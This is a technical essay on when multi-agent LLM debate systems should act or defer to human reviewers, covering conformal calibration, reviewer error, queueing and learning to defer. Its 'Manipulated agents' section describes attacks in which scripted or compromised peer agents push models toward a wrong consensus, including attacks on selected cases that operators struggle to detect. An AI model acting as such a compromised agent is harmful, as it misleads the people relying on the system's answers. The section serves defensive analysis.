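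A second check in the same paper, with one budget for the whole benchmark, looks much better: acted-on accuracy ranged from 91.5% to 96.8% across MMLU-Pro subjects and from 94.6% to 99.2% across BBH subtasks. But this check tests something different, because the same threshold applies to every subject and the system can act on fewer answers in a hard one. Wang and colleagues note that no subtask fell below the accuracy that the guarantee implies, but on MMLU-Pro that floor is only about 65%. The 91.5% minimum is also hard to reconcile with *From Debate to Decision*, where law answers with a pooled probability of at least 0.95 were right only 82% of the time. The debates in the two papers were not identical, so the discrepancy is a reason for caution but doesn't prove a mistake.

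### Calibrating each group separately

The usual remedy is to calibrate each group on its own cases, as *From Debate to Decision* does for each subject. A shared cutoff leads to different error rates across subjects. Excluding every option with a pooled probability below 0.016 would remove the correct answer on about 10% of law questions but on fewer than 5% of mathematics questions. Separate cutoffs give each subject the same coverage, although coverage can still differ between smaller groups within a subject.

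*Budgeted Act-or-Defer* includes a theorem for groups that gives each group its own neighbour search and its own share of δ. As stated, the theorem limits the probability that a case belongs to the group and also leads to a wrong action. This guarantee is very weak for a small group. Law makes up 13% of MMLU-Pro, so a limit of 0.15 would hold even if the system answered every law question wrongly. But the proof works within each group, so it supports the more useful claim that the limit applies to the wrong-action rate among law questions alone.

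Calibrating each subject separately requires more data. Dividing δ among eight subjects raises the sampling allowance with 512 neighbours from 0.0765 to about 0.089. Finding enough neighbours is a bigger problem, because after the paper's splits only mathematics and physics would have more than 512 calibration debates of their own. With 256 neighbours, the allowance is 0.126 and the smallest budget that permits any action is about 0.18, even for agents that never err.

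A simple threshold with a binomial bound needs fewer cases. To show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the acted-on answers in a group are wrong, an operator needs at least 29 acted-on calibration cases if none is wrong, or about 105 if five are. Making the claim for eight groups at once raises the minimum from 29 to 49 per group. These counts include only cases that pass the threshold, and in law only about one in five does.

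### Too few labelled cases

A small calibration set does not invalidate either guarantee, but it affects the two methods differently. For prediction sets, average coverage stays on target, but the coverage from any one calibration set varies more. At α = 0.05, the true coverage from a single calibration set has a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points with 100 cases, 1.0 with 484, and 0.3 with 4,000. The system cannot determine whether its own calibration set produced coverage above or below the target.

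The local bound reacts by deferring. Wang and colleagues varied the number of debates available to the neighbour search on MMLU-Pro at β = 0.15:

| Debates in the search | Automation rate | Wrong-action rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,319 | 26.8% | 0.6% |
| 2,659 | 23.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,329 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The sampling allowance is the same in each row, but the neighbours become less similar. The nearest 512 debates are a tenth of the largest pool but 39% of the smallest, so the bias allowance grows until almost nothing qualifies. (The main experiments reached 29.8% with only about 3,300 debates, so this test must have differed in some other way too.)

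GPQA has 546 questions and MuSR has 756, leaving about 218 and 302 debates for the search. The rule never acted on either benchmark at any fixed budget up to 0.30. Wang and colleagues consider this intended behaviour, since the system defers when it lacks evidence. When their selection procedure chose budgets of 0.77 and 0.76, the system acted on 53.3% of GPQA cases with 82.5% accuracy, and on MuSR it acted in only two of ten splits. They describe budgets this large as a sign of insufficient data rather than settings to deploy.

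Their breakdown of the bound helps to separate caution from a lack of data. For the median GPQA case, 81% of the neighbours were right, but allowances of 0.08 for bias and 0.12 for sampling reduced the bound to 0.61. At β = 0.30, the threshold is 0.75, so the allowances alone prevented action. For the median MuSR case, only 73% of the neighbours were right, which would have been too low even with no allowances. (The breakdown is only a rough guide, because it lists a threshold of 0.81 for both benchmarks, while the selected budgets imply thresholds below 0.30.)

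Deferring on MuSR seems prudent because the agents' final answers are wrong on 34% of its questions, and at the usual costs the system should act only on answers that are at least 90% reliable. On GPQA, the local bound makes poor use of the data. The final answers are wrong on 28% of questions, so a system that always acted would have stayed within a budget of 0.30. *From Debate to Decision* also had only 273 GPQA questions for calibration, yet its live rule with α = 0.05 acted on 96 of the 273 test questions and got 88 right. A binomial bound on the eight errors limits the wrong-action rate across all test questions to about 5.2% with 95% confidence.

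An operator could not learn this from the deferrals alone. Even if all 218 neighbours were right, the bound could not exceed 0.88, so at β = 0.15 the system would defer every GPQA question regardless of the agents' ability.

### Learning from cases after deployment

If conditions keep changing, the operator can keep adjusting the rule. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, changes the working error level after every case:

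α_next = α_now + γ × (α − miss)

Here α is the target long-run share of misses, γ is a small step size, and "miss" is 1 if the set did not contain the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so 19 successes offset one miss. The share of misses approaches 5% over time, even if the questions or the models change. But the method requires the correct answer for every case.

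An act-or-defer system receives correct answers mostly for the cases it defers, because a reviewer supplies them. An answer it acts on may never be checked unless something goes wrong. These selective labels can push the rule in the wrong direction. In law at α = 0.05, about 16 (3%) of the 533 fourth-round sets with several answers missed the correct one. Since this is below the 5% target, updates based only on reviewed cases would gradually loosen the rule and make the system act more often. The updates would never include the 18 one-answer sets, 4 of which were wrong.

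Random audits can correct this. If reviewers also check a random 5% of the answers that the system acts on, each audited case can stand for 20 in the calculations. Suppose the error rate on these answers was 5% during calibration and has since doubled. An alarm set at 16 errors in 200 audits would detect the change about 86% of the time, and would go off about 4% of the time if the rate were still 5%. At the usual costs, 200 audits cost as much as 20 wrong actions.

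Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study the opposite kind of selective feedback. Their system gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only when it answers rather than abstains. It repeatedly picks a confidence threshold at random, favouring thresholds that have performed well. Feedback on an answer with a confidence of 0.80 also shows how every threshold below 0.80 would have done, so the system learns faster than if it had to try each one.

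The method makes no assumption that questions come from a fixed source, but its guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With 30,000 questions and 1,000 possible thresholds, the theorem allows the error rate to exceed the target by about 7.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, even if the system answers everything. In practice it did better. With a 10% target on mixtures of two sets of factual questions, GPT-5.4 had these error rates among the questions it answered:

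| Share of questions from the harder set | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% |
| 40% | 8.7% |
| 60% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 13.8% |

Across these tests, the error rate stayed at roughly 16% to 21% on the harder set and 5% to 7% on the easier one. The system met its 10% target only when low error on easy questions offset high error on hard ones, so continual updating did not solve the subgroup problem. In a simulated conversation between agents, with changing topics and the same target, the error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% for a system that always answered.

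A debate system would need to adapt this method to its own labels. Reviewed cases show what would have happened if the system had acted on them, but labels for the other cases have to come from audits.

### Manipulated agents

Deliberate manipulation is harder to correct because the attacker can wait until calibration is over. Hu and Su calibrated four small open models on answers each model gave alone, then showed them scripted peers that all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%, but it was above 93% when the peers disagreed.

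The damage was greater on questions the models were unsure about. Average coverage across the four models fell from 87% to 47% on a group of low-confidence questions that the sets had previously covered well. An attack on a selected tenth of all questions lowered coverage on those questions from 92% to 52%, but lowered overall coverage only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

Hu and Su also applied the rule of acting on one-answer sets. Of the questions where the pressure turned the leading answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer in 12.1%. For Qwen2.5-32B alone, the largest model they tested, the figure was 71.4%. That model was also the most confident before it saw its peers' answers, so high initial confidence did not prevent these errors.

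Hu and Su present this as a defeat of the AWS method. That claim is too strong, because Conformal Social Choice calibrates on completed debates, so its thresholds already reflect agents' ordinary tendency to conform. The experiment shows what can happen if manipulation begins after calibration, or if the operator calibrates on solo answers. When Hu and Su calibrated on answers given under the same pressure, coverage returned to 90%, but the system acted on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% without pressure. Calibrating each model separately still left coverage for three of the four models well below the 90% target.

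An operator would easily notice an attack on every case, because pressure lowered the automation rate from 44.6% to 9.2% with the original calibration. But an attack on a few selected cases would barely change the overall automation rate, and the operator cannot measure coverage without knowing the correct answers.

If one of three agents is compromised, its probabilities can raise or lower each pooled probability by at most one third, so an answer that leads by more than two thirds stays ahead in that round. The agent can still cause needless deferrals, for example by giving a second option a probability of 0.015 in engineering. The limit also does not cover the agent's influence on the other agents in the next round, which is how a wrong consensus would form.

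### Answers without a list of options

All the AWS tests are multiple-choice, so every agent assigns probabilities to the same options. In an open-ended task, one agent might write "330 metres" and another "about 1,080 feet", and software must recognise that these are equivalent before it can pool them. The correct answer may also be missing from every response. If at least one agent proposes it in only 80% of debates, no set built from their proposals can reach 95% coverage. Wang and colleagues suggest generating candidates first and then filtering them with a conformal method, but leave this to future work.

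A rule for acting needs a confidence score for the leading answer and past cases that show whether such answers were right, but not a full list of possible answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses such a rule to return one response or abstain, and controls the error rate among accepted responses instead of the coverage of a set. Lee and colleagues also accept or withhold a single answer, using a score based on whether five sampled responses agree in meaning. Thresholds and local reliability bounds could therefore extend to open-ended debates more easily than prediction sets.

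Calibration is harder with free-form answers because someone has to decide whether each one is right. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, and it agreed with human annotators on 91.7% of about 4,300 responses. If such a judge made mistakes equally often on right and wrong answers, a system with a true error rate of 5% would appear to have an error rate of about 12%. If its mistakes were mainly accepting plausible wrong answers, the system would look safer than it is. The guarantee applies to the judge's verdicts, so the operator has to check a sample of them by hand before relying on the guarantee.

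## What happens after the system defers

The wrong-action rate counts every deferred case as harmless, but a person still has to answer it and may get it wrong. If the reviewer is wrong on a share h of the deferred cases, then

total error = wrong-action rate + deferred share × h

Neither AWS paper tested human reviewers, so h is unknown for both methods. Their results do show how small h has to be for deferral to make the answers more accurate.

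### How accurate the reviewer has to be

On MMLU-Pro, the local bound of Wang and colleagues acted wrongly on 4.4% of cases and deferred 28.9%. A system that always acted on the final answer would be wrong on 15.7%. Deferral therefore lowers total error only if 4.4 + 28.9 × h is less than 15.7, which requires h to be below about 39%. The same calculation for the other benchmarks gives very different limits:

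| Benchmark | Deferred | Error if always acting | Highest useful h | Total error, h = 10% | Total error, h = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 28.9% | 15.7% | 39% | 7.3% | 13.1% |
| BBH | 15.6% | 8.3% | 34% | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| LogiQA | 72.1% | 24.2% | 29% | 10.4% | 24.8% |
| ARC | 24.5% | 4.5% | 9% | 4.8% | 9.7% |

Deferral improves accuracy only if the reviewer's error rate is below roughly the agents' own rate on the deferred cases, because the reviewer's answers replace theirs. On ARC, the agents would have been right on about 91% of the deferred questions, so a reviewer who errs one time in ten would make the results slightly worse.

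The limits are lower when reviews have a cost. If a wrong answer costs 50 and a review costs 5, as in the earlier examples, h must be below about 29% on MMLU-Pro and 19% on LogiQA. On ARC, deferring would cost more than always acting even with a perfect reviewer, at 2.38 per case compared with 2.25.

Rein and colleagues, who published the GPQA benchmark in 2023, reported that experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they had web access and spent over half an hour per question on average. With the local bound, the system acted wrongly on 9.4% of GPQA cases and deferred on 46.7%. If experts answered the deferred questions with the same error rate as on the full benchmark, total error would be about 26%, a little better than the 28% from always acting. With non-experts,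 it would be about 40%.

That calculation probably overestimates how well the reviewers will do, because the deferred cases tend to be harder for people too. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people working without help did worse on the examples for which a model's prediction set was large. An operator who tests reviewers on randomly chosen cases will therefore tend to underestimate h.

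The reviewer's errors also change the cost rule. Deferring now costs c_d + h × c_w instead of c_d, so acting is at least as cheap when

p ≥ 1 − c_d/c_w − h

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 50 and deferring carries a penalty of 5, the confidence threshold for acting is 0.90 with a perfect reviewer, 0.80 with a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, and 0.70 with one who is wrong 20% of the time. With a mediocre reviewer, a high threshold can produce more errors than a lower one.

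### Approving wrong answers and overturning right ones

A reviewer can fail by approving a wrong answer or by replacing a right one. In the final-round test in *From Debate to Decision*, the prediction sets would have sent reviewers 480 wrong unanimous answers and 1,097 right ones. Here is how three invented reviewers would handle those 1,577 cases:

| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change in right answers |
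|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 70% of errors, spoils 10% of right answers | 336 | 110 | +226 |
| Corrects 40% of errors, spoils 20% of right answers | 192 | 219 | −27 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second reviewer catches two in five errors but overturns slightly more right answers than wrong ones, because right answers are more than twice as common. The third accepts every answer without reviewing it and would be right 70% of the time. Anyone who judged reviewers by overall accuracy would rate the third above the second, and might not notice that the review had become a formality.

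The proportions are similar on LogiQA, but the sets flagged many more unanimous answers. They flagged about 946 wrong answers and 2,329 right ones, together three-quarters of the 4,339 test questions.

### Queues and limited capacity

At ten minutes each, the 1,577 MMLU-Pro reviews would take about 263 hours. Whether a team can keep up depends on how close the load is to its capacity. Suppose a system receives 20 cases an hour and its one reviewer can handle 6. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from deferral to decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals):

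| Share deferred | Reviews needed per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.0 | 1 hour |
| 28.9% | 5.8 | About 4.5 hours |
| 35% | 7.0 | Grows without limit |

Raising the deferral rate by four percentage points more than quadruples the delay. The rate is also likely to rise when conditions change. In the earlier example, where law questions became more common, reviews would increase by about three-quarters. The system would therefore overload its reviewers just when its own answers had become less reliable.

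If the team can review only a fixed number of cases, the operator has to choose the threshold to fit that number. The local bound's results on LogiQA at three budgets show the consequences, here for 1,000 cases:

| Reviews | Wrong actions | Total errors, h = 10% | Total errors, h = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 721 | 32 | 104 | 212 |
| 463 | 70 | 116 | 186 |
| 250 | 128 | 153 | 191 |
| 0 (always act) | 242 | 242 | 242 |

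With a reviewer who errs on 10% of cases, more review always helps. With one who errs on 25%, the middle setting is best, because moving from 463 reviews to 721 takes away answers that were wrong only about 15% of the time and gives them to someone who is wrong more often. (The table assumes that h stays the same as the mix of deferred cases changes, which is unlikely to be exactly true.)

A wrong-action budget can conflict with a cap on reviews. For example, a team that can handle only 250 reviews has to accept 128 wrong actions, whatever budget the user declared. When the two limits conflict, the system needs another option, such as leaving a case unanswered or holding it until a reviewer is free. If it acts whenever the queue is full, the guarantee doesn't cover those actions.

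Capping the number of reviews has the same effect on the cost rule as raising their price. Cutting reviews from 463 to 250 means acting on answers that are wrong about 27% of the time. With a perfect reviewer and a cost of 50 per error, that makes sense only if a review costs nearly 14, rather than 5. An operator can use this figure to judge whether another reviewer is worth hiring.

### Learning to defer

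The two AWS methods use only the agents' probabilities, so they would defer the same cases to a professor of law, a physicist or a temporary worker. Learning to defer trains the deferral rule on past answers from both the expert and the machine, which lets the rule account for where each tends to be wrong.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). Besides accuracy, they were concerned with fairness, since a model that defers to a biased decision-maker passes some cases on to that bias. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), then gave a practical way to train such a system. They add one more output to a classifier, for "defer", and minimize

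loss = −log g(correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log g(defer)

where g is the probability the network assigns to each output. The first term rewards the network for favoring the correct answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on training cases that the expert answered correctly.

Suppose the probabilities of two possible answers are 0.70 and 0.30, and the expert is right on 95% of such cases. The loss is lowest when the outputs for the two answers and "defer" are in the ratio 0.70 to 0.30 to 0.95, which gives 0.36, 0.15 and 0.49. "Defer" has the highest value, so the case goes to the expert. In general, the ideal rule defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the machine's best answer.

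Learning to defer compares the reviewer's chance of being right with the agents', so it can reverse the decisions of a rule based only on the agents' chance. Suppose the reviewer is a lawyer. On a contract question, the agents have a 0.70 chance of being right and the lawyer 0.95. On a physics question, the agents have a 0.60 chance and the lawyer 0.40. A threshold of 0.65 acts on the contract question and defers the physics question, for an expected 1.10 right answers out of two. Learning to defer does the opposite, for an expected 1.55. When reviews are limited, the best cases to review are those where the reviewer's chance exceeds the agents' by the most, which are not always those where the agents are least sure.

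The main drawback is that the deferral rule has to be trained on the expert's own answers, and it may be wrong for the next person who takes the job. Cresswell and colleagues describe a related system by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), which learns a deferral policy for one expert and combines it with prediction sets. They criticize its test with human participants because the experimenters selected the images by hand, which breaks exchangeability.

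A debate system could use a simpler version. Reviewers would answer a few hundred deferred calibration cases, and the operator would use their answers to estimate h separately for each subject and put those estimates into the cost rule. This would keep the system from sending physics questions to a lawyer, though it would miss differences within a subject.

### Several tiers before a person

Many systems that don't act on their own answer can ask a stronger model before asking a person. Jung and colleagues' small and large judges formed such an LLM cascade. CascadeDebate puts multi-agent debates at the boundaries between model tiers and human experts, so that agents can try to settle a case before it moves to a more expensive level.

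The total-error formula extends to this design. Suppose a first debate settles 600 of 1,000 cases with a 3% error rate, a second debate among stronger models settles 250 with an 8% error rate, and experts answer the remaining 150 with a 20% error rate. The three levels produce 18, 20 and 30 errors. The experts see only 15% of the cases but account for 44% of the errors because they get the hardest cases. Wrong consensus is also a problem at each boundary, since a case that the first debate confidently gets wrong never reaches the stronger models or the experts.

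Cascades can also send hopeless cases to a person sooner. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) lets the small models at the start abstain, instead of passing every uncertain case up to the largest model first. On average, this raised the abstention rate by 4.1% while reducing cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%. If a person reviews every abstention, the additional reviews could easily cost more than the model calls saved. For a debate that rarely settles anything useful after the second round, early deferral would shorten the reviewer's wait.

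### Showing reviewers the candidate set

A reviewer could see only the question, or also the agents' answer, the debate transcript or the prediction set. Wang and colleagues propose giving reviewers the prediction set to narrow their choice. The sets narrow it only modestly where the system defers most, keeping an average of about seven of ten options in law and three of four on LogiQA.

How much a set helps depends on the person using it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users, an expert verifier who always finds the right answer if the set contains it and a random guesser who picks any option in the set. On the law questions with several candidates, the verifier would be right 97% of the time. The guesser would be right roughly one time in seven, far less often than the agents' leading answer. Real reviewers are somewhere in between, so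 only experiments with people can show how useful the sets are.

Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered randomized trial with 450 paid participants, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. The tasks were to identify the object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds (ObjectNet), the emotion in a Reddit comment (GoEmotions), and the type of thing a name refers to (Few-NERD). Participants saw no suggestions, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set with the same coverage as the top three. Both groups with suggestions also knew the coverage rate.

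The table gives the differences in accuracy as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread among participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Top three vs no help | Conformal set vs no help | Conformal set vs top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| GoEmotions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Few-NERD | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

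All of these differences except the first were statistically significant. The sets made people much faster on Few-NERD, but on GoEmotions the group without help was the fastest.

These results are more encouraging for prediction sets than for deferral. On GoEmotions, participants with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, while the model's first choice was right 67.2%. Sending every comment to these participants would have raised the error rate from 33% to 41%. The model alone also beat the assisted participants on Few-NERD. The participants were members of the public doing everyday tasks, so experts in their own field might do better.

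The trial also includes cases that a reviewer in a debate system would never see, because Conformal Social Choice acts by itself when the conformal set contains a single answer. Cresswell and colleagues found that conformal sets helped most in those cases, so the effect on deferred cases alone is probably smaller than the table suggests. Slightly larger sets seemed to help less. When the average GoEmotions set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 options, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

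A larger experiment had less favorable results. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to label 16 images each. Participants saw no prediction, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set. On ordinary images, people who saw conformal sets were at best as accurate as those who saw the top answer or top ten answers. On images corrupted with effects such as blur, snow and frost, the sets gave some advantage, especially when small.

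The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' participants chose from a much larger range of labels, and about 5% of the sets for ordinary images contained more than 60 labels. Their top-one and top-ten displays also showed the model's probabilities, whereas Cresswell and colleagues' top-three lists did not. A short list with probabilities may be more useful than a long list without them. In a debate, the operator already has the pooled probabilities and could show them next to each candidate.

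*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against generalizing about the best coverage level or algorithm from any single experiment. Neither trial used language-model debates or showed participants an argument for the model's answer.

### Whether reviewers may choose outside the set

An operator can require reviewers to choose from the candidate set or let them ignore it. In a large study, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) found that people did better when they had to choose from the set. They were also more likely to be right when the set was smaller.

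*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines a harm that average accuracy hides. A person who would have answered correctly alone may fail because the prediction set leaves out the right answer. Suppose 95% of sets contain the right answer. A reviewer who is free to choose any answer gets 80% of those cases right and 60% of the rest, for a total of 79%. Requiring the reviewer to choose from the set raises accuracy to 88% in the first group and lowers it to zero in the second, for a total of 83.6%. The requirement improves average accuracy, but in 3% of all cases it causes an error that the reviewer would not have made.

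Straitouri and colleagues use conformal risk control to keep the frequency of this harm below a limit the user sets. On data from two human studies, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so a stricter limit can reduce accuracy.

For debates, the case for letting a reviewer choose an answer outside the set is stronger than these averages suggest. When agents confidently agree on a wrong answer, the set can leave out the right one, and a reviewer who must choose from the set cannot correct the error. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* notes that organizations often keep a person involved so that someone can respond when conditions change. Requiring that person to choose from the set removes this flexibility.

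Sets can also help some groups of cases more than others. In the human experiments of *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), sets usually improved accuracy compared with no help, but on two of three tasks they widened the gap between groups. Sets designed to have equal coverage in every group made the gap worse, even on the third task. *From Debate to Decision* equalizes coverage across subjects, so reviewers may get the least help in the subjects where the agents are weakest and the sets are largest.

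### Over-reliance on the agents

A review protects against the agents' errors only if the reviewer can disagree with the agents. Zhang and colleagues found that people tended to rely too much on a model's predictions, even when these were poorly calibrated. Cresswell and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a few kinds of object that the model often misidentified, such as bandages and batteries. On these, people who saw the model's suggestions tended to do worse than people who didn't.

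Participants in that trial seemed to take the stated coverage into account. They chose from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, where the stated coverage was 94%, 92% and 98%. They chose from the top-three lists slightly more often than the lists' coverage justified. But matching the coverage does not mean that people rejected the right sets. Someone who rejects 8% of sets at random also matches a coverage of 92%, and gains nothing from it.

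Debate transcripts could make over-reliance worse. After a wrong consensus, the final round contains three arguments for the same wrong answer and possibly none against it, so a reviewer who reads it first sees a one-sided case. An earlier round may be more useful, since agents that later agreed often disagreed at first. The operator could also ask reviewers to answer before they see anything from the agents, and then show them the candidate answers. This takes more time per case, but it produces an independent answer and a record of how often the agents' output improves or worsens it.

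An operator can test these options by mixing questions with known answers into the review queue. Randomly assigning about 290 deferred questions to each of two displays would usually be enough to detect a difference between error rates of 20% and 30%. A smaller sample can show whether review is worthwhile. If reviewers get 20 of 100 known-answer questions wrong, a binomial bound puts h below about 28% with 95% confidence. At the local bound's observed wrong-action rates, total error would then be at most 12.5% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 15.7% from always acting. On LogiQA it could be as high as 23.4%, only slightly below the 24.2% from using no reviewers.
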